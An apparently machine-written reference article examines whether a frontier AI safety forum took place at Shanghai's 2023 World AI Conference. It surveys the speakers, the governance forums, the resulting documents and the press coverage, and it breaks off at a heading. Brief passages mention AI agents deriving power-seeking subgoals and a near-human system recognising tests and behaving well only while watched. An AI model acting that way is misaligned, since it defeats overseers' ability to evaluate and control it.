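# Frontier AI safety and governance at the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai

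## The 2023 conference and the date of the first forum

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly congress and trade fair that Shanghai has hosted since 2018, together with Chinese ministries and national academies. The 2023 conference ran from 6 to 8 July, four months before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Speakers at WAIC that year discussed the risks of AI, and several forums dealt with its governance. But the earliest WAIC event on record under the name Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum took place on 5 July 2024, and there is no known record of the forum in 2023.

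"Frontier AI" in that name means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The host in 2024 was Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

A 2023 date is still easy to believe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier AI safety in China "really took off" that year, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Concordia AI also ran a session with almost the same name in Hong Kong in December 2023.

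### The evidence on a 2023 forum

Most of the evidence comes from publications by Concordia AI, which both hosts forums and publicises them. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report by three of its staff (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) with the same title as the podcast, lists its work as policy advice in China, building up technical safety research there, and international cooperation. The report describes Concordia AI as independent, with no funding from any government or political group, and discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Concordia AI also has some role in the Chinese system, as deputy chief expert of a safety committee in the country's AI industry alliance.

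The first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, appeared in the summer of 2023 and covered about three months, from a speech in Beijing on 26 May to a draft law of 15 August. WAIC fell in the middle of that period. The newsletter's stated subject was China's part in reducing AI risks, above all extreme risks from frontier models. In a section on its own recent work, Concordia AI described a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment that it had co-hosted on 10 June at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI (the BAAI Conference). The issue also covered regulations released on 13 July, five days after WAIC closed, but it did not mention WAIC. That would have been a very odd omission if Concordia AI had just hosted a frontier-safety forum in Shanghai.

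Concordia AI compared Chinese AI conferences in a report released on 23 October 2023, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. The report's summary said that before 2023, frontier risks were too uncommon a topic to receive dedicated discussion at either of China's top two AI conferences, WAIC and the BAAI Conference. For 2023, the summary named the BAAI Conference and the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology gathering in Beijing, as events with in-depth discussion of these risks, but did not name WAIC. The two events may have been examples rather than a complete list, so a session in Shanghai remains possible. Still, the summary mentioned WAIC when discussing earlier years, so a dedicated forum there in 2023 would have been the obvious example to include.

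Zhou, Ng and Tse's May 2024 list of the organisation's achievements supports the same conclusion, since it includes the Beijing forum of June 2023 but no event at WAIC. The list is selective, so it is only weak evidence.

Two events had nearly identical names. On 9 December 2023, Concordia AI moderated and chaired a "Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum" in Hong Kong, part of a larger conference organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Seven months later, it hosted the "WAIC Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum" in Shanghai and published a long account of it (Concordia AI, 2024), which does not describe the forum as the first or second of its kind. A reference to a "2023 forum" of this name may well combine the year of the Hong Kong session with the location of the Shanghai one, though no source confirms that anyone made this mistake.

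### How WAIC 2023 was organised

A forum of this kind should also appear in the official plans for July 2023. At a press briefing on 29 June, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) set out the conference's sponsors, format and subjects. The city sponsored the event with seven national bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency), the ministries of industry and of science, the Cyberspace Administration (which regulates online content and data), the Academies of Sciences and of Engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. The theme was "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future". The main venue was the World Expo Exhibition and Convention Center, with branch sites in the Pudong and Xuhui districts and further events elsewhere in the city.

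The format, which organisers called "1+1+2+10+N", consisted of an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions (on technological innovation and on industrial development), ten themed forums, and an unspecified number of smaller "ecosystem" forums.

Much of the event was a trade fair. The city expected more than 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres, over 30 foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), more than 100 procurement tours and over 20 meetings to match buyers with sellers. It announced some 1,400 guests, including four winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Shen (2023), reporting on the plenary session of 6 July, observed that almost no discussion of AI at the conference could avoid large language models.

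The city also named ten "frontier directions" for discussion: foundation models, smart chips, AI for science, robotics, brain-like intelligence, the metaverse, autonomous driving, data, rule of law and security, and blockchain. "Frontier" here just means new technology. In the Chinese list that Wenhui Daily (2023) printed on the opening day, the item on law and security is 法治与安全, and 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". For English readers, Zhou, Ng and Tse use "safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "security" to mean protection of the AI systems themselves from attack. An English translation of the programme could therefore include the word "safety" even if no session covered frontier risk.

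The city promised an "inclusive, prudent, and innovation-friendly approach" to governance. It planned forums on AI governance, the ethics of science and technology, and achievements in trustworthy AI. It expected the forums to produce documents on the ethics of foundation models, risk assessment, the law of autonomous driving and generative AI. None of these titles mentions frontier AI safety, but some of the content came close to the subject. For example, Tongji University presented guidelines on the risks of ChatGPT-style models, which Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) covered.

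The sub-forum whose title comes closest to frontier safety was held on 7 July, on the opportunities and risks for the artificial general intelligence (AGI) industry in the era of large models. AGI is AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Wenhui Daily's report on the forum, *算法创新算力突围孕育 新范式* (2023), has a headline about new algorithms and a breakthrough in computing power. It quotes Dai Qionghai of Tsinghua University calling computing power the biggest bottleneck for AI. It also gives a forecast that intelligent computing would use 500 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about 5 per cent of world generation, and discusses light-based chips that might reduce that use. The report contains nothing about people losing control of AI systems, though another speaker may have raised the subject without the newspaper mentioning it.

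One plenary talk also had safety in its title. On 6 July, in a general session, the roboticist Jianwei Zhang spoke on the prospects of general AI and the "Challenges of Safety and Ethics", according to Crossmodal Learning's *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023).

Reports from later years are consistent with a late start. In July 2024 Zhang Yi (2024), a reporter for Wenhui Daily, wrote that every WAIC had set aside a section for AI governance, but that none before had treated it at such a high level, so often and with so many participants. Zhang counted at least ten high-level forums on safety and governance. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Schedule for WAIC 2024* (2024) also gives that year's conference a longer name, the "World AI Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference counts that year's plenary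 session focused on AI safety as the first.

Missing records cannot prove that an event never happened, but they count for more when someone had reason to record it. Concordia AI announced its own forums in Beijing, Hong Kong and, later, Shanghai, so it is very unlikely to have hosted one at WAIC in 2023 and left it out of its newsletter. A large forum by another organiser is also unlikely, since the newsletter covered other organisers' events too and the city had named its main governance forums in advance.

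Small sessions are harder to rule out. The Pudong government's *WAIC to kick off in Pudong* (2023) announced one main forum, two themed forums and about 20 others in Pudong, which was only one of several sites. A company or institute could have held an afternoon session on frontier risks, under a Chinese title with several possible translations, without any newspaper coverage. A complete programme of the N forums would settle the question. A single invitation or agenda from July 2023 with the forum's name on it would also settle it, and the 2024 date would then have to be corrected.

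### Frontier risk and trustworthy AI

Whether a 2023 session counts as a forerunner of the 2024 forum depends on the definition of frontier AI. For the Hong Kong session, Concordia AI defined it as "highly capable AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks". Zhou, Ng and Tse use a wider definition. They place AI systems on a grid by generality and potential for harm, and count as frontier AI both highly capable general models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. AlphaGo, which plays Go, is excluded because it is narrow and low-risk. The boundary moves with the technology. In their 2024 grid, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is a frontier model, but its predecessor GPT-3, from 2020, no longer is.

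AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In 2023 a group at Peking University released Beaver, a set of open-source tools for a variant that adds safety constraints. The resulting model did better on safety measures than Alpaca, an earlier chatbot model. Concordia AI welcomed the work in its first newsletter but thought it was unclear how promising the approach was.

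Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The idea had reached Chinese diplomacy by the summer of 2023. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, China's ambassador Zhang Jun asked for safeguards so that humanity could "press the stop button at critical moments". The draft AI law of 15 August, written by scholars outside government, would similarly have required providers of the riskiest AI services to make sure that a human could step in or take over at any point during automated operation.

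Trustworthy AI is an older and broader label that covers reliability, data security, privacy, traceability and accountability in AI products. Chen's magazine report on WAIC 2023, *当AI沾染人类恶习之后……* ("When AI picks up human vices", 2023), opens with a chatbot being asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person. The chatbot answered that they were two different men and gave a short biography of each, although Lu Xun was Zhou Shuren's pen name. A session on trustworthy AI deals with failures of this sort, where a product is wrong or opaque and its users need some assurance. At WAIC 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a public institute under the industry ministry, started a joint community on large language models with more than a dozen companies. This came amid a wider discussion of reliability, which Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible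 AI solutions* (2023) describes.

At the 2024 forum, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called for early detection of AI agents that derive dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, from the goals people give them. More accurate answers would fix the error about Lu Xun but not this problem, because an agent can seek power without making factual mistakes, and one that reasons well may be better at gaining it.

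In practice, the same institutions work on both. CAICT promoted reliable language models at WAIC in 2023, and a year later it brought a safety benchmark to the frontier forum, meant partly to test "red lines" that AI must not cross.

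## What the main speakers of July 2023 said about AI risk

Two speakers on the opening day of WAIC 2023, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk and Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, spoke at some length about AI that might outgrow human control. Both appeared by video. Musk asked for oversight of advanced AI, while LeCun rejected strict regulation and argued that only open source could make AI platforms safe. The Chinese scientists whose talks are on record spoke mostly about what AI could not yet do.

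### Announced guests and actual speakers

The speakers who made the news differed somewhat from those Shanghai had advertised. On 29 June the Shanghai Municipal Government announced four Turing Award winners (David Patterson, Joseph Sifakis, Manuel Blum and Andrew Yao) and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt as guests. It also said executives from Tesla and other companies would attend, but did not name Musk, or LeCun, who is also a Turing laureate. On 8 July Wenhui Daily printed remarks by LeCun, Yao and Patterson on a page about the Turing winners at the conference. Sifakis and Blum do not appear on that page, though they may have spoken at one of the smaller forums.

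| Guest | Part in the conference | Subject on record |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Video address, opening ceremony | Computing power, robots, superintelligence, self-driving cars |
| Yann LeCun | Video conversation with Yu Kai, opening ceremony | Guardrails, regulation, open source |
| Zhang Bo | Talk, probably in person | ChatGPT's abilities and faults |
| Andrew Yao | In person, opening ceremony | Robots and faster machine learning |
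| Jianwei Zhang | Plenary talk, probably in person | General AI, safety and ethics (title only) |
| David Patterson | Science plenary, 6 July | Energy use of AI |
| Joseph Sifakis, Manuel Blum, Michael Levitt | Announced beforehand | No talk on record |

Patterson was concerned about the environment. In the plenary talk that Shen reported, he cited estimates that training a language model emits between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. He had found in his own research that most companies use more energy running their models than training them.

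Yicai Global (2023) may have mislabeled a conversation between Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, and Saif Rahman, the president of the engineers' association IEEE, by captioning it as a discussion of AI safety. Its Chinese sister outlet, Yicai, advertised the same conversation under the title *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023), with questions about how IEEE would promote cooperation and train talent, though safety may also have come up.

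### Musk on computing power and oversight

Musk's address lasted eight minutes, according to *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI* (Qu and Cao, 2023). He said digital computing power was growing explosively, so the gap between machines and biological brains kept widening and human intelligence made up a shrinking share of all the thinking capacity on Earth. He also expected robots to outnumber people one day, perhaps by a wide margin. He said this would raise productivity enormously, but people would need to take care that the robots benefited humanity.

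He put general AI in a separate class from robots and self-driving cars. Wenhui Daily reported the next day that he described it as a computer intelligence smarter than all humans and said that Tesla did not specialise in it. He worried about tens of thousands or even millions of advanced computers with this intelligence, which would be more capable than people, so he wanted regulation to keep them working in an orderly way. *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He Qi, 2023) quoted him in English as seeing "some chance of a negative future" that people should do everything possible to prevent.

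The ratio alone does not support Musk's conclusion. Engines have been stronger than people for two centuries, but nobody fears that they will take over, because engines have no aims. A similar gap in thinking power would be dangerous only if the machines also had goals and those goals differed from what people want. Press accounts of the speech contain no argument for either condition. The growth in computing power does support a more modest worry, that people could not check the work of so many machines by hand if something went wrong.

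The accounts also don't specify who should do the overseeing or which systems it should cover. Musk had been more specific earlier in the year, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts China’s AI capabilities will be strong, reports say* (2023). Soon after WAIC, he told two members of the US Congress that he and Chinese leaders were in "strong agreement" on the need for AI oversight, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said he had warned senior officials in China that a digital superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. He made the argument much more bluntly there than in Shanghai, though this is only his own account of a private meeting.

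In his only dated forecast, Musk said he thought Tesla would reach full self-driving, "maybe what you would call level four or five", later in 2023, according to TechNode's *Elon Musk praises China's AI prowess, expects Tesla to achieve full self-driving* (2023). At those levels, a car needs no human supervision, at least under set conditions. He called the forecast speculation and admitted that he had missed earlier ones. He missed this one too. When Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still sat in the front passenger seat to monitor each car.

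### LeCun on guardrails and open source

LeCun spoke with Yu Kai, founder of the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics. Accounts of the conversation, including Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), report LeCun's views but not Yu's, so it is unclear whether Yu agreed.

LeCun made one proposal about how to build AI and another about who should control it. He favoured "objective-driven" AI, which acts to meet goals set by its designers. Designers could add further goals as guardrails, such as being honest, deferring to human aims and not deceiving or dominating people. According to Wenhui Daily's report of 7 July, a system that broke such a rule would get feedback resembling fear or pain. LeCun admitted that the engineering would be very hard and suggested starting with an AI about as intelligent as a rat. Researchers would learn how to train it to behave well in a sandbox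 (a closed test environment), then raise its abilities step by step towards the human level.

Starting small is sensible because mistakes at that level do little harm. But a system close to human intelligence might understand that it is being tested, which a rat cannot do. Good behaviour early on would then be weak evidence of good behaviour at the stage that matters most.

The Wenhui Daily page set out LeCun's case for open source in the first person. He predicted that everyone would deal with the digital world through AI assistants, which would become a store of all human knowledge. If a few companies controlled these assistants, he argued, those companies would have far too much power over what people know. Training the assistants would also require material from a great many sources, which he thought favoured open systems. He said open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe,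 benign and useful in the long run. He also said he completely disagreed with people who wanted strict regulation of AI out of fear of its results.

This is a good argument against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies, but it is weaker as an argument about safety in Musk's sense. It also fits poorly with LeCun's own guardrails. If the guardrails are goals inside the system, anyone who can download and modify the system can try to remove them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises LeCun's answer from a later discussion. He argued that openness speeds up progress and makes AI safer through transparency, because many people can examine the system. He compared the outcome he expected to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. The comparison works well for accidental faults, which outsiders can find and repair, but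 less well for deliberate misuse, because a repaired version does not stop someone from running an altered one.

LeCun also had a professional stake in the question. Meta released its Llama 2 model for free download later that month.

One sentence in the Wenhui Daily text probably misreports LeCun as saying that the best way to reach human-level AI is to build larger autoregressive language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Two weeks later, on a slide for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, wrote that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". Digital Watch also reports that he expected human-level AI to come from designs beyond current language models. A translator or editor may have left out a "not". The error reverses his safety proposal, which was to build a new kind of system partly because it would be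 easier to control.

### Where Musk and LeCun disagree

Musk and LeCun both thought that machines could one day match or exceed people, and both wanted constraints on them. Musk feared machines more capable than people and wanted an outside authority to oversee them. LeCun feared that a few owners would control the technology, and he expected engineers to build the constraints into it. Each man's remedy can worsen the problem the other feared. Strict rules are easiest for large companies to meet, so they could produce the concentration that LeCun warned of. Open release puts powerful systems in the hands of people whom no regulator can supervise.

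If human-level AI is far off and arrives gradually, there is time to test guardrails on weaker systems, and openness carries little risk in the meantime. If it arrives quickly, open release is very risky, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. LeCun told the Shanghai audience that no general AI existed and that every intelligence was specialised. HKUST (2023) summarised his message at a Hong Kong symposium that year as human-level AI being "years or decades" away, with open source "the only option". By the time of the Digital Watch summary, he thought human-level AI possible within five to ten years. That leaves less time for his step-by-step approach, but he still supported open source.

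Most speakers on the opening day were closer to LeCun on timing, according to Wenhui Daily. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, saw no sign that strong AI would arrive soon and called drawing software an extension of the user's own thoughts. He said people who worried too much might miss many opportunities. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, said he liked to listen to comic dialogues before going to sleep and could not believe that a machine would ever surpass such amusing souls. These remarks do little to rebut Musk, since a machine could be dangerous without artistic or comic talent. Hou Yang, the head of Microsoft in China, listed six principles for responsible AI, including fairness, reliability and privacy.

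LeCun's other forecast, that there would be many more open-source models, has come true. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found that the best open models were rapidly catching up with closed ones and that disputes over the value and risks of open models had grown fiercer. It listed the safety risks of openness among the unanswered questions. At WAIC that same month, Shum spoke again, this time with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reported praise for open-source models' contribution to innovation. Forums on frontier safety, by contrast, would include a warning against open-sourcing the most capable models.

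### Zhang Bo and the school song

Zhang Bo, the honorary head of Tsinghua University's AI institute, worried about a more immediate risk. He probably attended in person, since he had lectured elsewhere in Shanghai the day before, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Professor Zhang Bo, Academician of Chinese Academy of Sciences, was invited* (2023).

About a year earlier, while ChatGPT was still in the laboratory, Zhang had asked it for the lyrics of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He corrected it with the real lyrics, but it still got them wrong when he asked again on later occasions. According to Wenhui Daily, he concluded that the model's output is unpredictable and that correcting it does not stop it from repeating a mistake.

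The second fault has a fairly ordinary explanation. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, pointed out at the same conference that a model can keep track of the context within a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends, so a correction typed into one chat would be gone by the next. The song is good evidence that ChatGPT was unreliable, but not that it was resisting correction in the way that worries people who study loss of control.

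Zhang still thought highly of ChatGPT as a step towards general AI. He said it conversed much like a person and could handle many tasks in any field, whereas earlier AI did a single task in a limited field. It fell short of general AI because it could do this only with language. He attributed its abilities to three advances: representing the meaning of words as numbers, the transformer (a network design that weighs how the parts of a text relate to each other), and training models to predict the next word without human labels.

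Zhang was troubled that even the developers could not explain where the abilities came from. The same system produced both astonishing results and nonsense, and he thought that understanding how it worked was the "golden key" to further progress. He mainly wanted that understanding in order to make AI safe, controllable and reliable enough for industry. But the point applies equally to Musk's superintelligence and LeCun's guardrails, because an inspector who cannot see why a system acts as it does can judge it only by its behaviour.

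He also predicted that governance of generative AI would be unstoppable. China's rules of 13 July soon supported this prediction, and WAIC's title still included the word "governance" in 2025.

### Jianwei Zhang and Andrew Yao

Crossmodal Learning published no summary of Jianwei Zhang's plenary talk, so it is not known what he argued or whether he used 安全 to mean safety or security. He also led a panel on humanoid robots.

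Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who attended in person, also talked about robots. In CGTN's *Exclusive interview with Turing Award laureate Chi-Chih Yao* (2023), he said the next step after language models was "embodied AGI", meaning general AI with a body. At the opening ceremony, he led a discussion with three younger researchers, including Yang. He said the next goal was a robot with sight, hearing and other senses that could teach itself new skills in any surroundings.

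Robots can learn by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things out and is rewarded for success, but learning a new skill this way often took months. In his MIT slides, LeCun complained that the method needs "insane amounts of trials". Yao described an algorithm by his Tsinghua colleague Gao Yang that learned hundreds of times faster and cut the training to a few hours. He thought it had shifted a long dispute among leading researchers over whether reinforcement learning was worth pursuing in the method's favor, but that general AI still had a long way to go. There is no report of him discussing the dangers of such machines.

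Robots have become more prominent at WAIC since then. China Daily reported that visitors in 2025 watched a boxing competition between robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, though a boxing match does not show that a robot can teach itself new skills in whatever environment it is placed.

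## Governance forums of July 2023, their documents and the press coverage

The governance forums at WAIC 2023 dealt mainly with harms that AI products were already causing, such as forged images, leaked data and bias, and with who should be liable for them. The known reports of these forums contain nothing on the loss of control that Musk and LeCun had discussed. The forums produced half a dozen documents, all voluntary. Binding rules on generative AI followed on 13 July, though the main regulator had approved them in May.

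### The sessions

CGTN's *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023) reported on 8 July that several forums were dealing with regulation and risk, but did not name them. The most detailed official plan on record covers only the branch site in Zhangjiang, a technology district in Pudong. According to Shanghai Maritime University's overview of the conference, *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍*, the organisers built that site's programme around the metaverse and software developers.

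The table lists the sessions that can be reconstructed from press reports and one host's website. "By" before a date means a report of the session appeared that day.

| Session | Date | Host | Speakers on record | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI women's forum | 6 July | Not named | Siddharth Chatterjee, Liu Jie, company executives | Jobs, gender bias |
| Intelligent Society Forum | By 7 July | Tongji University and partners | Gabriela Ramos (video), Karman Lucero | Ethical, legal and governance risks |
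| Ethics of generative AI (one or more sessions) | 7 July | Not named | Shahbaz Khan, Wang Liming, Ren Aiguang, Bi Chunli | Copyright, data, self-regulation |
| Opportunities and risks for the AGI industry | 7 July | Not named | Dai Qionghai, Wang Yu | Computing power, energy |
| Trustworthy AI (one or more sessions) | By 8 July | Not named | He Jifeng, Tang Qi | Reliability, forged content |

The Intelligent Society Forum has the fullest record. Tongji University's *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (2023) lists four co-organisers, two of them the university's own research centres. The organisers wanted to explore laws, standards and institutions for a society of intelligent machines "ahead of time". That aim could include long-term dangers, but the speeches Shine reported were about the present.

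Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, warned by video that biased data lead AI systems to reproduce discrimination, especially against women and underrepresented groups. She also pointed to the carbon emissions of language models. She proposed addressing these problems with UNESCO's existing recommendation on the ethics of AI, whose principles include proportionality, fairness and sustainability. Shine wrote that 103 member states had adopted it, probably a misprint for 193, the number that adopted it in 2021. Karman Lucero, a researcher at Yale, described how the United States governs AI.

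On 7 July, Shahbaz Khan, who heads UNESCO's regional office for East Asia, said that people stood "at the precipice of a new era" and that AI raised ethical challenges needing immediate attention, according to China Daily's *Ethical governance of AI urged at WAIC* (2023). He also compared AI with the great inventions of ancient times and spoke of its power to reshape societies, economies and education. In the quoted remarks, he named no specific danger and asked for no new institution.

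The women's forum was mostly about work. Li Shuang, a company executive, predicted that AI would probably take over any job in which each decision takes less than five seconds, Wenhui Daily reported. Siddharth Chatterjee, the UN's resident coordinator in China, wanted more women among AI developers so that algorithms would not pick up gender bias.

### What the documents asked for

Tongji University released its guidelines on ChatGPT-style models together with a risk assessment. Shine reported that the university wanted to encourage people to put ethical guidelines into practice. The newspaper did not specify any of the rules, so it is unclear whether Tongji was addressing developers, the companies that use their models, or regulators.

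Tongji also published a narrower white paper with the search company Baidu, on legal responsibility for self-driving cars at levels four and five, the subject of Musk's forecast. Much of traffic law assumes a driver who can be at fault. Without one, a court might have to decide whether the carmaker, the software supplier or the owner is responsible. Baidu had an interest in the answer because it runs robotaxis.

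The proposal on trustworthy AI came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Wuhan University and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. According to Shine, they called for more research into trustworthy systems and more awareness of data governance, privacy and ethics. The proposal seems too general for anyone to object to or fail to comply with. Ant Group also had a commercial interest in the subject, as it presented new tools for assessing AI-generated content at the same conference. AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper* describes another document released there, with chapters on the security of large models and on assessment tools.

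CAICT's community of large-model developers, whose members included Alibaba, Baidu and JD, had three main tasks: to provide an open service platform for language models, support exchange between industry and universities, and reduce "potential governance risks". The first two would help the industry grow regardless of progress on the third. Still, a standing group of the main developers could be useful to a regulator, because it gives officials one place to discuss new problems.

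On 7 July the institute's ethics research centre released a draft convention on the ethics of generative AI for comment. Bi Chunli, the centre's deputy director, invited companies, academies and research institutions to join. The convention was self-regulatory, so it would depend on members keeping their word. But Ren Aiguang, an official at CAICT's parent ministry, promised at WAIC that the ministry would support the drafting of industrial standards and regulations. The ministry had set up two expert committees on ethics in April. A company could reasonably have read the draft as a hint of later requirements.

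Huanqiu reported that a centre for testing and verifying large models was launched at the opening ceremony, as part of Shanghai's effort to build up its AI industry. The centre might have mattered more for safety than any of these texts, because testing is how a developer would find out whether a model had dangerous abilities. However, the report does not specify what the centre would test for.

International governance received little attention at WAIC beyond the UNESCO speeches. The UN's industrial development agency founded a global alliance on AI in industry and manufacturing, but its purpose was to spread the technology rather than restrain it. There is no report of anyone at WAIC proposing a treaty or a new international body for advanced AI. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council later in July that AI carried a risk of human extinction,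 and he proposed a working group there on its near-term and long-term challenges.

### The rules of 13 July

China's interim measures on generative AI came out soon after WAIC but are very unlikely to have resulted from it. According to the decree that issued them, the Cyberspace Administration approved the measures at a meeting on 23 May, six weeks before the conference. Officials could still have changed details before 10 July, the date of the decree. Four of the seven bodies behind the measures also sponsored WAIC, so some of the people promising "agile governance" in Shanghai probably knew roughly what the measures would contain.

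The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Concordia AI noted that regulators had dropped some of the strictest demands from their April draft. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that training data and output were "truthful and accurate", and to retrain a model within three months of a report that it had produced banned content.

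Concordia AI also observed that the measures do not address extreme risks such as loss of control. The gap is larger because the measures exclude research that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer could train and run a very powerful model internally without being subject to them. This exclusion makes more sense for the harms discussed in the WAIC forums, since a forged picture or a false answer does most of its damage once it reaches the public.

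### Present harms and frontier risks

Forged content got the most practical attention. Tang Qi of the Shanghai company IntSig explained how its software recognises altered photographs, phone screenshots and bank statements. Privacy and data security came up at least as often, though mostly as general principles. Zhou Kezhang, chairman of a large construction company, warned more specifically that a leak of confidential data could be fatal to a firm.

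On liability, Wang Liming, a law professor at Renmin University, thought infringement disputes were the biggest challenge for generative AI, because it is hard to say who has committed the infringement. He considered existing Chinese law sufficient for now but wanted compliance standards and possibly special legislation soon. Bias came up mainly in the speeches by the two UN officials, Ramos and Chatterjee.

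None of the reports mentions catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) mentioned people using AI for illegal purposes, and its example of a countermeasure was software for spotting tampered images. Musk and LeCun spent a few minutes on loss of control, but it apparently had no session of its own.

He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came closest to connecting the two groups of risks. CGTN reported that his criteria for trustworthy AI included models whose workings people can interpret. Interpretability would help a bank explain why its software refused a loan and help an inspector find out whether a far more capable system was pursuing a hidden aim. Shine's account of his remarks lists data security, traceability, accountability and legal ethics, but not interpretability.

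Loss of control could be discussed publicly in China. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had called for preventing it in a speech in Beijing on 26 May, and Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to do so in public. Six weeks later, Baidu's contribution to the governance forums in Shanghai was the paper on car accidents. A likely reason is that the forums brought together companies with products to sell and officials about to regulate them, and both needed immediate answers on liability and data.

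### How the press covered the conference

Many of the first reports led with the trade fair. *Record number of companies attend global AI conference in Shanghai* (Li, Zhou and Gong, 2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, opened with the number of exhibitors. China Daily's *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He Qi, 2023) did much the same. The city government's English report, *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2023), began with generative AI and robots. Yicai Global's photo report, presented as business leaders sharing their views on AI, put Musk and Tang Xiao'ou first.

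Coverage of Musk's address best shows what each outlet kept and cut. Huanqiu, in Chinese, led with his remarks on the growing gap in computing power and called this the most critical time for human civilisation, but left out his request for oversight. Wenhui Daily, also in Chinese, included both the danger of superintelligence and the request, near the end of an article whose headline was about China's future strength in AI. TechNode and Fox Business, in English, put the same praise of China in their headlines.

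China Daily's articles differed in how they reported Musk's remarks. A report by He Qi included his warning about the future. The newspaper's article on ethics quoted him as saying that people needed to make sure "it" benefited humanity, and explained in brackets that "it" meant artificial intelligence. Wenhui Daily printed what seems to be the same sentence, but about robots. China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023), which came from a Shanghai website for recruiting foreign talent, mentioned only his "insights" into general AI and his company's progress.

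The press gave more attention to LeCun's argument for open source than to his guardrails, the goals he wanted designers to build into AI systems. Huanqiu reported his claim that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe, which the recruitment site softened to the "importance" of open source. Neither described the guardrails. Wenhui Daily described them and reported his objection to strict regulation, although its headline was also about open source.

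The governance forums got their best coverage in English. Shine published two full articles on them, and CGTN and China Daily published one each, not counting a brief notice from CGTN. CGTN's piece on trustworthy AI digressed to a vice minister's figures on how much faster smart factories worked, and did not mention Musk or LeCun. Wenhui Daily opened its report on the forum about the AGI industry's "opportunities and risks" with a story about the mathematician Terence Tao giving five problems to a large model. A year later, a reporter for the same newspaper justified the conference's new attention to governance by citing a statement heard at the venue that less than 1 per cent of computing power went to safety.

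These differences only partly follow the language of the articles. Most of the outlets belong to Chinese state or party media groups, so their English articles are largely Chinese journalism for foreign readers. About a dozen articles are also too few to show how the Chinese press as a whole treated AI risk.

China Daily's article on ethics covered some of the wider debate by mentioning the open letter calling for a pause, which Musk had signed in March 2023. But it wrongly listed Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun as signatories. LeCun had publicly denied signing at the time, and he argued against strict regulation at the conference the day before the article appeared.

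## Forums devoted to frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

A full-day forum devoted to alignment and loss of control took place in Beijing four weeks before WAIC 2023 opened. Concordia AI helped run that forum and the four later ones in the table below. Several people spoke at more than one of these events or had also appeared at WAIC 2023, and their topics depended a good deal on the occasion.

| Date | Place | Forum | Documents and tools released |
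|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2023 | Beijing, BAAI Conference | AI Safety and Alignment | None on record |
| 9 December 2023 | Hong Kong | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum | Draft report on best practices |
| 5 July 2024 | Shanghai, WAIC | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Recordings of the talks |
| July 2025 | Shanghai, WAIC | AI Safety and Governance Forum | None on record from the forum itself |
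| 19 July 2026 | Shanghai, WAIC | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | Risk monitor, test database, draft report on emergencies |

### Beijing, June 2023

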